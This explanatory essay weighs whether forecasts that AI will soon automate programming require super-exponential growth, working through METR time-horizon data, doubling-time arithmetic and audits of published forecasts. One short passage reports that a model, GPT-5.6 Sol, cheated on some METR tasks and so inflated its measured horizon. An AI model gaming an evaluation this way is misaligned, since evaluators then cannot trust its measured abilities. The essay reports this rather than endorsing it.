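# Does automating programming soon require super-exponential AI progress, and how can the two kinds of growth be told apart?

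## What is being forecast, and what the two kinds of growth are

Forecasts of AI progress usually extend a measured trend. The forecaster picks a quantity that tracks what AI systems can do, plots it against the systems' release dates, and continues the trend until it reaches the level chosen to represent a milestone. For programming, a common choice is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI completes with a given probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025.

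Some forecasters think AI could automate programming within a few years. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) gave a substantial chance that AI would outdo human programmers by 2027. In the August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave their median dates for a system that could replace an AI company's programmers: November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. These dates assume that companies go as fast as they technically can.

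A forecast that AI will do all programming by a given year doesn't necessarily assume that progress will keep accelerating. A quantity that grows at a steady percentage rate eventually reaches any finite level, and it does so soon if the rate is high or the level is low. The forecaster has to assume continued acceleration only if steady growth would reach that level too late. Whether the forecast requires acceleration therefore depends on what "do all programming" means and how fast the relevant quantity is already growing.

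### Four outcomes that people call automating programming

AI writing most lines of code is the easiest outcome to reach, but it is a weaker milestone than it seems. The AI company Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years 2021 to 2024, and METR (2026) used this figure to estimate how much more a researcher gets done. If each new line is as good as an old one, the gain from coding agents was more than twofold in every economic model METR tried. This is a large gain, but research output does not rise eightfold with the code, because coding is only part of a researcher's job.

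Completing most programming tasks on request is harder for AI, and most coding benchmarks test this ability. A person still chooses the task, describes it and checks the result, and the checking can cancel much of the gain. Some work is worth handing over only if the AI succeeds more than 98% of the time. METR has warned that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure then takes a human longer to fix.

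An automated coder is an AI system that can replace all the human programmers at a leading AI company. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead test for this by whether the company would rather fire its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This test takes account of vague instructions, huge code bases and the need for reliability, whether or not any benchmark covers them. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and Lifland and colleagues doubt that any finite one does, so they have begun to forecast from coding uplift as well, meaning how many times faster AI makes the engineers. Kokotajlo's rough figures are 2 times in August 2026 and 20 times for an automated coder.

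Full automation of AI research goes further still, since researchers also choose which experiments to run and interpret the results. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, use the term superhuman AI researcher for roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) sets its milestone at automating 99% of AI research and development work. Because definitions of "automation" differ, two people can give dates five years apart while disagreeing about very little, or give the same date for quite different milestones.

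### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, began with 170 tasks, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person a few seconds. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. One of the longest, which takes eight hours, is making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

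The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. They set each task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times, but had to estimate the length of 21 tasks themselves. Next they ran 13 AI models, released between 2019 and 2025, about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or a failure.

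For each model they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks to near-certain failure on long ones:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the set by this measure, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, those two values give a β very close to 1, so the model's odds of success are about h divided by t. On a four-hour task, its odds would be about one to four, a 20% chance.

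The last step was to plot the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fit a straight line. On that line, h doubled every 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon doubled at almost exactly the same rate. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time over the whole record was 196 days with either set, though the results from the larger set fit a straight line slightly less closely.

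Even the first paper showed signs of a faster pace. The 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of about three months. But Kwa and colleagues had only six models from 2024 and early 2025, and they found the faster pace hard to distinguish from noise.

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, not by how long an AI can work unattended. AI agents usually finish a task several times faster than a person would. Success rates also vary among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people who are relatively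 new to the work. On five real problems from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

Individual horizon estimates are also rough. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The argument about acceleration depends on the slope of the trend, which is more reliable. An unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts the estimates for all the models in the same direction and leaves the slope about the same.

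Time horizon covers a narrow range of work. For general capability, many forecasters use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Anthropic keeps an internal version, AECI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear account of how the two differ. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics drives more of the movement at the top of Epoch's. Neither score has a natural unit, such as hours, so it isn't meaningful to say that a model's ECI doubled. People instead compare points gained per year, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points in the same time.

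### Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Growth is exponential when the doubling time stays constant, and super-exponential when the doubling time keeps shrinking. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling takes up the same height, exponential growth makes a straight line and super-exponential growth bends upward. Both accelerate in the everyday sense, since each year adds more than the year before, but in debates about AI forecasts, "acceleration" normally means that the doubling time is getting shorter.

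The table shows how many months a quantity that starts at 1 takes to reach each size. In one column, every doubling takes 6 months. In the next, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (6 months, then 5.4, 4.9, 4.4 and so on). In the last column, growth speeds up once. The first three doublings take 6 months each, and every later doubling takes 4 months.

| Size reached | Every doubling takes 6 months | Each doubling 10% shorter | 6 months three times, then 4 months |
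|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 11.4 | 12 |
| 8 | 18 | 16.3 | 18 |
| 16 | 24 | 20.6 | 22 |
| 32 | 30 | 24.6 | 26 |
| 1,024 | 60 | 39.1 | 46 |
| 1,048,576 | 120 | 52.7 | 86 |

Infinitely many of the shrinking doublings fit into five years, because their lengths in months add up to 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60. Super-exponential growth whose formula reaches infinity at a finite date is called hyperbolic. Here the size after t months is about (60 / (60 − t))^6.6, which grows without limit as t approaches 60 because the denominator approaches zero.

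Super-exponential growth need not be hyperbolic. Suppose the nth doubling took 6/n months, so that successive doublings took 6 months, 3, 2, 1.5 and so on. The doubling time would shrink toward zero, but the sum of the doubling times would have no upper limit, so the quantity would remain finite at every date. The doubling time could also shrink toward a floor, say 4 months, in which case the growth would look more and more like an ordinary exponential.

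An infinite time horizon has a sensible meaning, even though an infinite value is normally a sign that a formula no longer describes reality. Kwa and colleagues point out that a system that could do every task human experts can do, at a given success rate, would have an infinite horizon at that rate. This would mean only that no human task was too long for the system.

The choice between these curves can move a forecast by about two decades. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from Lifland and Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, has one parameter that determines whether time horizon grows super-exponentially. According to METR, changing only that parameter could shift the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

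### A single speed-up can pass for super-exponential growth

The two right-hand columns of the table differ by at most two months up to a size of 32, which is too little to detect with measurements as noisy as time horizons. At a size of one million, they differ by 33 months.

Averaging over the whole record makes a single speed-up look even more like super-exponential growth. In the single speed-up, the average doubling time since the start is 6 months after three doublings, 5.2 after five and 4.6 after ten. The average keeps falling even though growth has not accelerated since month 18. A smooth upward curve will also fit the whole record better than one straight line does, even though the record consists of two exponential stretches with a corner between them. To see this, one has to look at the later stretch separately and check whether it bends.

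The measured doubling times are consistent with both kinds of growth. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at roughly 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Super-exponential growth would produce a falling series like that, but so would one or two abrupt changes of pace that look gradual because there are few models in each period. The estimates for single years are also unreliable. Kwa and colleagues had calculated 104 days for 2024, compared with Greenblatt's 185.

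### Faster than before, or still getting faster

Reports of AI "acceleration" often leave unclear whether progress is still speeding up or only did so in the past. Similarly, knowing that a car went from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour a while ago doesn't tell you whether it is still speeding up.

The most discussed finding of late 2026 is that capability progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as over the preceding twelve months. This is how Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes METR's study of the company. METR would not have been surprised by a true factor anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative before METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared.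 Even if the factor of two is exact, two yearly averages show only that the pace changed, not whether it was still rising in October 2026.

A person can expect AI to automate programming and much else within about a year without believing that growth will be super-exponential from here on, though they do have to believe that the recent fast pace will last. When Lifland and colleagues extended that pace with no further acceleration, they still found that a superhuman AI researcher would more likely than not arrive by the end of 2027. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also separates early automation from continued acceleration. The METR study moved him strongly toward thinking that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately toward thinking that progress will then keep accelerating.

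A forecast can also be too low because it relies on an old doubling time. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from a previous best of about five, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she called her forecasts much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A shorter constant doubling time would explain her underestimate just as well as a shrinking one.

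Whether a bend in the line will continue depends on its cause, and there are three broad possibilities. First, the bend may come from how progress is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated how hard METR's tasks are for AI and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbs steadily. An AI improving at a constant rate would move quickly through that range and then appear to slow down. Second, the bend may come from more inputs, such as extra computing power or a new training method, in which case it lasts only as long as the inputs keep growing at the new rate. Kwa and colleagues suggested that training models to act over many steps might have given a one-time boost, although they thought it more likely to raise the growth rate. Third, AI may be improving AI, so that each better system speeds up work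 on the next. This feedback can keep shortening the doubling time without any outside push, as long as new ideas don't become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

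## Working out the growth rate that a forecast needs

Anyone who forecasts that AI will automate programming by a certain date implies a growth rate, whether or not they state it. To find it, choose the time horizon that would count as automation, H*, and take the longest horizon measured so far, H₀. The number of doublings between them is

n = log₂(H* / H₀)

If a forecast needs n doublings in T months, the required doubling time is T / n months on average. If this is shorter than the measured doubling time, the forecaster is assuming that growth will speed up. Otherwise, growth at the measured rate is fast enough. Because T / n is an average, it doesn't distinguish a single speed-up from super-exponential growth.

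### Starting from 16 hours

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its published record and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. That makes 16 hours a natural starting point for a forecast made that spring.

The table below counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000. It uses two measured doubling times. Seven months is the long-run figure from Kwa and colleagues, and 3.6 months is METR's figure for recent models as of November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports the second figure, which it took from the news site The Information. Forecasters could already see a similar pace in January, when METR found that horizons since 2024 had doubled every 109 days on its old tasks and every 89 days on its larger set.

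| Length of task AI must manage | Doublings from 16 hours | Months needed at 3.6 per doubling | Months needed at 7 per doubling | Doubling time required to get there in 12 months | Doubling time required to get there in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | 12 | 24 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| One working year | 7.0 | 25 | 49 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 37 | 72 | 1.2 | 2.3 |

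To check the middle row, divide 2,000 by 16 to get 125, which is just under 2⁷.

A forecaster who said in May 2026 that AI would manage month-long tasks within a year needed a doubling time of 3.5 months, almost exactly the recent pace. Forecasting year-long tasks within a year required a doubling time of 1.7 months, about twice as fast as the recent pace. Allowing two years for year-long tasks raised the required doubling time to 3.4 months, which is hardly any acceleration. But someone who expects the seven-month doubling time to continue will see acceleration in all three forecasts. So people who disagree about whether early automation requires super-exponential growth may be extrapolating different exponential trends.

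### A newer starting point

METR has since measured longer horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). It added more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could now finish tasks of about one work week, or roughly 40 hours.

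A working month is 2.1 doublings from 40 hours, a working year is 5.6 and ten working years is 9.0. At 3.6 months per doubling, AI would reach these lengths in July 2027, July 2028 and July 2029. These dates are less than two months later than those calculated from the earlier measurement of 16 hours in May.

Small errors in H₀ don't matter much either, because the formula takes a logarithm. In March 2026 METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, and the fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, a third of a doubling or little more than a month of progress at the recent pace. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings or about four months. The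 doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

Deciding what counts as success can matter far more. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, according to the technology news site eWeek (2026). These figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or more than 16 months of progress at the recent pace. METR doesn't consider its test reliable at the upper figure.

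### Choosing what counts as automation

Some definitions of automation require almost no growth in time horizon. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and said it might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. AI can write nearly every line without managing a long task, because a programmer can hand over small pieces of work one after another. If a horizon of one hour is enough, Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly had it when Amodei spoke, and his forecast needed no doublings.

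In November 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that, as far as he could tell, AI had still missed the 90% mark by September, though he called the situation somewhat complicated. He thought AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, but the staff reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. How much code AI writes also depends on how quickly programmers change their habits, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

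Amodei's 90% figure looks plausible at Anthropic by the second quarter of 2026, given the eightfold rise in merged code. If contributors wrote no more code by hand than in 2021 to 2024, AI wrote at least seven-eighths of the total. That share is also compatible with "essentially all", but writing that much of the code is still far from replacing the programmers.

The right H* is much less clear for an automated coder, which has to handle whole projects. Cotra argues for a fairly short one on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Several people can't usefully split the debugging of one failing test, but teams routinely split a month-long project and nearly always split one that would take a single person years. AI agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to keep making progress on a project of any size, with some of them acting as managers. If so, H* is 80 hours, only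 one doubling above 40 hours.

Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself be a two-month task. Two working months is about 333 hours. Growing from 40 hours to 333 would take 3.1 doublings, or 11 months at the recent pace.

The task length that AI must reach may also be much longer. If the 5- to 18-fold gap between METR's outside contractors and its own maintainers held for very long tasks, a project that takes an experienced insider one year would count as 5 to 18 years on METR's scale. In the Redwood Research analysis, Greenblatt also expects last-mile problems, because full automation would require many uncommon skills that most medium-length tasks don't test, and AI may be slow to acquire the last of them.

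### Adding reliability and real work

An AI that fails half the time still needs someone to catch its failures, so a forecaster may prefer the 80% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was a quarter of its 50% horizon, or two doublings shorter. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's first estimates for it, in February 2026, were about 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a difference of 3.8 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, requiring 80% reliability adds between 7 and 14 months to the forecast. The delay is similar for short and long tasks if the two horizons keep growing at the same rate.

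Requiring higher reliability adds more time. If work is worth handing to an AI only at 98% success, the AI's odds of success must be 49 to 1. On the logistic curve with β equal to 1, the 98% horizon is one forty-ninth of the 50% horizon, or 5.6 doublings shorter, which adds 20 months at the recent pace. This figure is rough because it relies on the far end of a fitted curve. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

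Work inside a company is also messier than a benchmark. Greenblatt guessed that AI's horizon on engineering tasks at an AI company was half its horizon on METR's tasks, which adds one doubling. More recent data suggest a bigger discount. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, METR-style estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, which adds 5.0 and 5.4 doublings respectively.

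The next table starts from 40 hours in November 2026 and applies these adjustments. It assumes that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon.

| What counts as automation | Doublings | Months needed at 3.6 per doubling | Months needed at 7 per doubling | Doubling time required to get there in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, 50% success | 2.1 | 7 | 14 | 11.6 |
| Year-long tasks, 50% success | 5.6 | 20 | 40 | 4.3 |
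| Year-long tasks, 50% success, real-work horizon half as long | 6.6 | 24 | 47 | 3.6 |
| Year-long tasks, 80% success | 8.0 | 29 | 56 | 3.0 |
| Ten-year tasks, 50% success | 9.0 | 32 | 63 | 2.7 |
| Year-long tasks, 80% success, real-work horizon 33 times shorter | 13.0 | 47 | 91 | 1.8 |

AI could complete year-long tasks with 50% success within two years even if growth were somewhat slower than the recent trend. Reaching 80% success in that time would require a modest speed-up. Adding the discount for real work at OpenAI would also require doublings twice as fast as the recent ones.

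That last result could come about in two ways. A single speed-up could cut the doubling time to 1.8 months at once and hold it there. Or the doubling time could start at 3.6 months and shrink by about 12% with each doubling, so that the thirteenth doubling took about three weeks.

The discount for real work is constant in every row of the table, so it delays automation without changing the growth rate. Naam finds that this discount has been growing. If it keeps growing, horizons on real work are doubling more slowly than the horizons METR measures, and the dates in the table are too early.

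### Greenblatt's audit of Anthropic's forecast

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Greenblatt's analysis is a useful worked example because he published it in November 2025, stated his own numbers and said how he would change his mind.

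He first made the prediction testable. He defined powerful AI as AI that could, without human help, do virtually all AI research and most scientific research that people can do remotely, and that could automate the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He would count the prediction as false if AI obviously could do none of this by the start of July 2027. Anthropic's wording varied in strength, so he treated the forecast as a probability of about 50%.

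Anthropic had published no intermediate predictions apart from Amodei's remarks about code, so Greenblatt worked backward from powerful AI in March 2027. He borrowed the stages of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and reaches a comparable level in September 2027. By his estimate, AI in October 2025 had only reached the scenario's level for June 2025, which left 27 months of the scenario's progress to make in 17 months. He therefore shortened each stage to about 60% of its length.

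The table shows what this timeline implies for engineering tasks inside an AI company. The doubling times assume that a day is eight working hours, a week is 40 working hours and "many months" means at least four.

| Date in the reconstructed timeline | Tasks AI usually completes, by the time they take an engineer | Speed-up of research engineers | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
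| October 2025 | 1.5 hours | 1.3 times | |
| March 2026 | One day | 1.8 times | 2.1 months |
| June 2026 | Two weeks | Almost 3 times | 0.9 months |
| September 2026 | Many months | About 5 times | 1.0 month or less |

AI would then fully automate research engineering in December 2026 and AI research in February 2027. The horizon would have to double every 1.25 months on average to grow from 1.5 hours to four months by September.

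Greenblatt compared this with METR's trend, which he thought predicted a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026. With his conversion factor of 0.5, AI would then complete half of company tasks that take about eight hours. He therefore expected December 2026 to look roughly like the reconstructed timeline's March 2026, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast. He put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%.

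He also considered ways progress might beat the trend. One is that time horizons might inherently accelerate, because each doubling could be easier than the last. But on the ordinary trend, time horizons would double only about twice in the following year, from roughly two hours to eight. Very strong super-exponential growth would have had to set in almost completely within that year, just after a period that a plain exponential fitted better. He granted that someone could fit such a curve to the past data, with somewhat overfitted parameters.

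Faster engineers could also speed up AI research. Greenblatt didn't think this would be enough, because even making engineers effectively ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. An algorithmic breakthrough could also change the trend, but he thought breakthroughs that large come roughly once a decade.

He was most persuaded by the objection that the trend rested on a short history. Over the 18 months to late 2025, AI went from barely being able to write software as an agent to being fairly good at it. Another 18 months of such progress might be enough to automate engineering, regardless of the time-horizon trend. This made him less certain, and he gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

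### How the audit held up in 2026

Greenblatt's trend forecast was too low. METR's measured horizon reached 16 hours, the limit of its tasks, in May, more than seven months earlier than he had forecast, and the November figure of about 40 hours is 1.3 doublings higher. His conversion factor implies that METR's horizon was about 3 hours in October 2025. Going from 3 hours to 40 in thirteen months takes 3.7 doublings of 3.5 months each, whereas his forecast assumed doublings of about six months. He wrongly expected progress to stay close to the slower trend until AI had automated much more of engineering.

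His main conclusion still holds, because the reconstructed timeline was much further off. Halving 40 hours gives 20 hours for company tasks, a level AI reaches in about April 2026 in the timeline. By September of that year in the timeline, AI completes tasks of many months, which are around five doublings longer. Even if task length had doubled every 3.5 months from October 2025, AI would not have reached four-month tasks until mid-2028. The speed-up of engineers was also closer to Greenblatt's forecast. Kokotajlo's rough estimate for August 2026 was 2 times, compared with almost 3 times in June and about 5 times in September in the timeline.

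The argument about super-exponential growth also holds up, though AI passed through the range he named faster than he expected. METR's best horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or one doubling every 2.5 months. The timeline needed later doublings to take a month or less, but the horizon took until about November to rise from 12 hours to 40. Both estimates are uncertain, but they show no sign of the very steep curve that the timeline needed.

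Greenblatt's reasons for expecting a gap between good benchmark results and full automation also still hold. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

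Greenblatt's claim that faster engineering has only a modest effect on AI progress is harder to judge. He underestimated the effect if AI help for engineers caused most of the twofold speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, but his estimate could still be right if more computing power or better training methods caused it.

He had also said in advance how he would change his forecast. If by June 2026 AI had made research engineers work at least three times as fast and was usually completing multi-week tasks inside AI companies, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15% and move his median date for the full automation of AI research to around mid-2029. If progress was faster than he expected but slower than the reconstructed timeline, he planned to shorten his own timelines and thought Anthropic should lengthen its. The measurements suggest that progress fell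 in this range.

Greenblatt still treated productivity as the important sign. He wrote in a later post that he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* includes the post in its reading list.

Anthropic's forecast is still open until his cut-off at the start of July 2027. For AI to complete even year-long tasks half the time by then, its time horizon would have to double every 1.3 months from November 2026.

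## Why task length could accelerate without faster research

Anyone who extends a measured doubling time into the future assumes that each doubling of the time horizon is about as hard as the last. Some forecasters think that later doublings are easier. If so, the doubling time will shrink even if AI companies improve their systems at a steady pace.

### Why the horizon might have to become infinite

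Kwa and colleagues noted that an AI that could do every task skilled people can do would have an infinite horizon. If anyone builds such a system, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially, because exponential growth would keep it finite on every date.

Daniel Kokotajlo made the same point with an example. Suppose an AI reliably does tasks that take professionals ten years. If task length grows exponentially, the AI needs four more doublings, perhaps two more years of progress, before it can do tasks that take 160 years. Kokotajlo found it hard to believe that the AI would still lack anything the longer tasks require. He proposed that each doubling takes about 10% less time than the one before.

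Chess shows how a measure based on human time can accelerate while ability rises steadily. Suppose researchers had rated chess programs by how long a grandmaster would have to think to beat them. The rating would have climbed for decades, then become infinite once no amount of thinking was enough. Yet the programs improved steadily on the ordinary scale of playing strength. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland similarly guesses that steady growth in the inputs to AI would make the Epoch Capabilities Index rise in a straight line while time horizons accelerated.

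In April 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic doubted that an AI better than any person would have an infinite horizon, because METR counts how often the AI succeeds, not how often it beats a person. People also succeed less often at longer tasks, so an AI could outdo them at every length and still fail most of the longest tasks.

Lifland later decided that an infinite horizon was more likely than not. He imagined human engineers working 100 times as fast, who could make 100 attempts in the time allowed for one. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The engineers' 80% horizon would then be infinite, provided that the chance per attempt never fell much below 2% and that they could recognise a successful attempt.

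### Why longer tasks might need few new skills

Even if the task horizon must eventually become infinite, it could grow exponentially until shortly before then. The argument for earlier super-exponential growth depends on the skills that long tasks require.

Lengthening the tasks an AI can do by a given factor may take fewer new skills when the tasks are already long. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, from AI Futures Project, gives this explanation, which is associated with the blogger Scott Alexander. Mark Zuckerberg, for example, spent twenty years building Facebook, but he didn't need a special skill for twenty-year projects. He programmed the site, raised money and hired people, one stage at a time, and changed his plans when something failed. This took many ordinary skills and a few general ones, such as learning new skills and knowing which to use. An AI that acquired the general skills could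 apply them to a project of any length. On this view, going from one-second tasks to one-day tasks requires more new skills than going from one year to 100,000 years, although both steps multiply task length by roughly 100,000.

In Lifland's version, very short tasks depend mostly on specialised knowledge, which an AI has to pick up piece by piece. Long tasks depend more on planning skills, such as dividing up the work, judging which approach is promising, and noticing and correcting mistakes. The same few skills recur across long tasks, so improving them helps with many tasks at once.

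He expects a substantial effect only once horizons reach weeks or months. To quantify this, he estimated how hard various horizon doublings were before checking what growth curve his estimates implied. In that curve, each doubling is about 7% easier than the last between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. He considers this weak evidence.

The blogger and computational physicist titotal is sceptical, arguing in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that later doublings of task length might be harder. An amateur can often do a week-long programming job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. AI systems also learn from huge numbers of examples, and there are far fewer examples of long projects than of short ones. Both sides rely mainly on intuition, since nobody has measured how much harder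 a two-year task is for an AI than a one-year task.

### How much the dates move

Suppose the next doubling takes d months and each later one takes k times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

d + dk + dk² + … + dkⁿ⁻¹ = d(1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k)

If the first doubling takes d months and each later doubling takes k times as long as the one before, n doublings take d(1 − kⁿ) / (1 − k) months. When k is less than 1, kⁿ approaches zero as n grows, so infinitely many doublings take d / (1 − k) months. Kokotajlo's figure of 10% means that k is 0.9. If the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months.

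The table starts from METR's 16-hour horizon of May 2026. The 125-year row uses Lifland's estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need. According to a discussion on the AI Futures Project blog, this was his estimate when his group published a new model in December 2025. He set it that high because METR's tasks are tidier than real work.

| Length of task AI must manage | Doublings from 16 hours | Months if doublings stay at 3.6 (k = 1) | Months if k = 0.95 | Months if k = 0.9 | Months if k = 0.8 |
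|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| One working year | 7.0 | 25 | 22 | 19 | 14 |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 37 | 30 | 24 | 16 |
| 125 working years | 13.9 | 50 | 37 | 28 | 17 |
| No limit | Infinite | Never | 72 | 36 | 18 |

Shrinking doubling times make little difference to when AI can do month-long tasks. Going from constant doubling times to k = 0.9 brings that date forward by little more than a month, because the first few doublings still take nearly as long. The same change brings the date forward by 6 months for year-long tasks, 13 months for ten-year tasks and 22 months for 125-year tasks. The exact value of k also matters more for longer tasks.

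A higher required horizon and shrinking doubling times can largely cancel out, so people who disagree about both can still expect similar dates. Someone who thinks AI needs a 125-year horizon, and that each doubling will take 90% as long as the last (k = 0.9), expects to wait 28 months. Someone who thinks a one-year horizon is enough, and that doubling times will stay constant, expects to wait 25 months.

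### How the *AI 2027* forecast used the idea

Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, which they defined as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of their two methods extended METR's trend for 80% horizons. It started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and used a median doubling time of 4.5 months.

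Lifland gave a 45% probability to exponential growth, 45% to super-exponential growth and 10% to growth that slows down. Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively. Each doubling took 10% less time than the last in the super-exponential case and 10% more in the slowing case.

The two forecasters differed widely on the task horizon required. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months, which is 10 doublings from 15 minutes. Lifland's was ten years, or 16.3 doublings, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. If growth is exponential, with the horizon doubling every 4.5 months, it would reach Jurkovic's median in 45 months and Lifland's in 73. If growth is super-exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last, the waits fall to 29 and 37 months, and the gap between them shrinks from 28 months to 8.

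These figures leave out the other parts of the forecast, including the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast. They also leave out AI's effect on research. Lifland and Jurkovic added that effect to every run, so even their "exponential" runs curved upward over time.

In May 2025 Lifland revised the method so that super-exponential growth became more likely as horizons lengthened. This delayed his median date by 5 months, and a better treatment of diminishing returns to research delayed it by 13 months. Together with some smaller changes, these revisions moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029.

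### How the AI Futures Model uses it

The AI Futures Project replaced this forecast in December 2025 with a three-stage model. The first stage ends with an automated coder. In the second, AI improves at choosing experiments and learning from them, until it becomes a superhuman AI researcher. The third covers how quickly AI then improves itself.

Shrinking doublings matter mainly in the first stage. The model ties the time horizon to effective compute, the computing power developers would need to train an equally capable system with present-day methods. Faster research appears as faster growth in effective compute, so the model can separate it from easier doublings. The model also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, and for help from AI.

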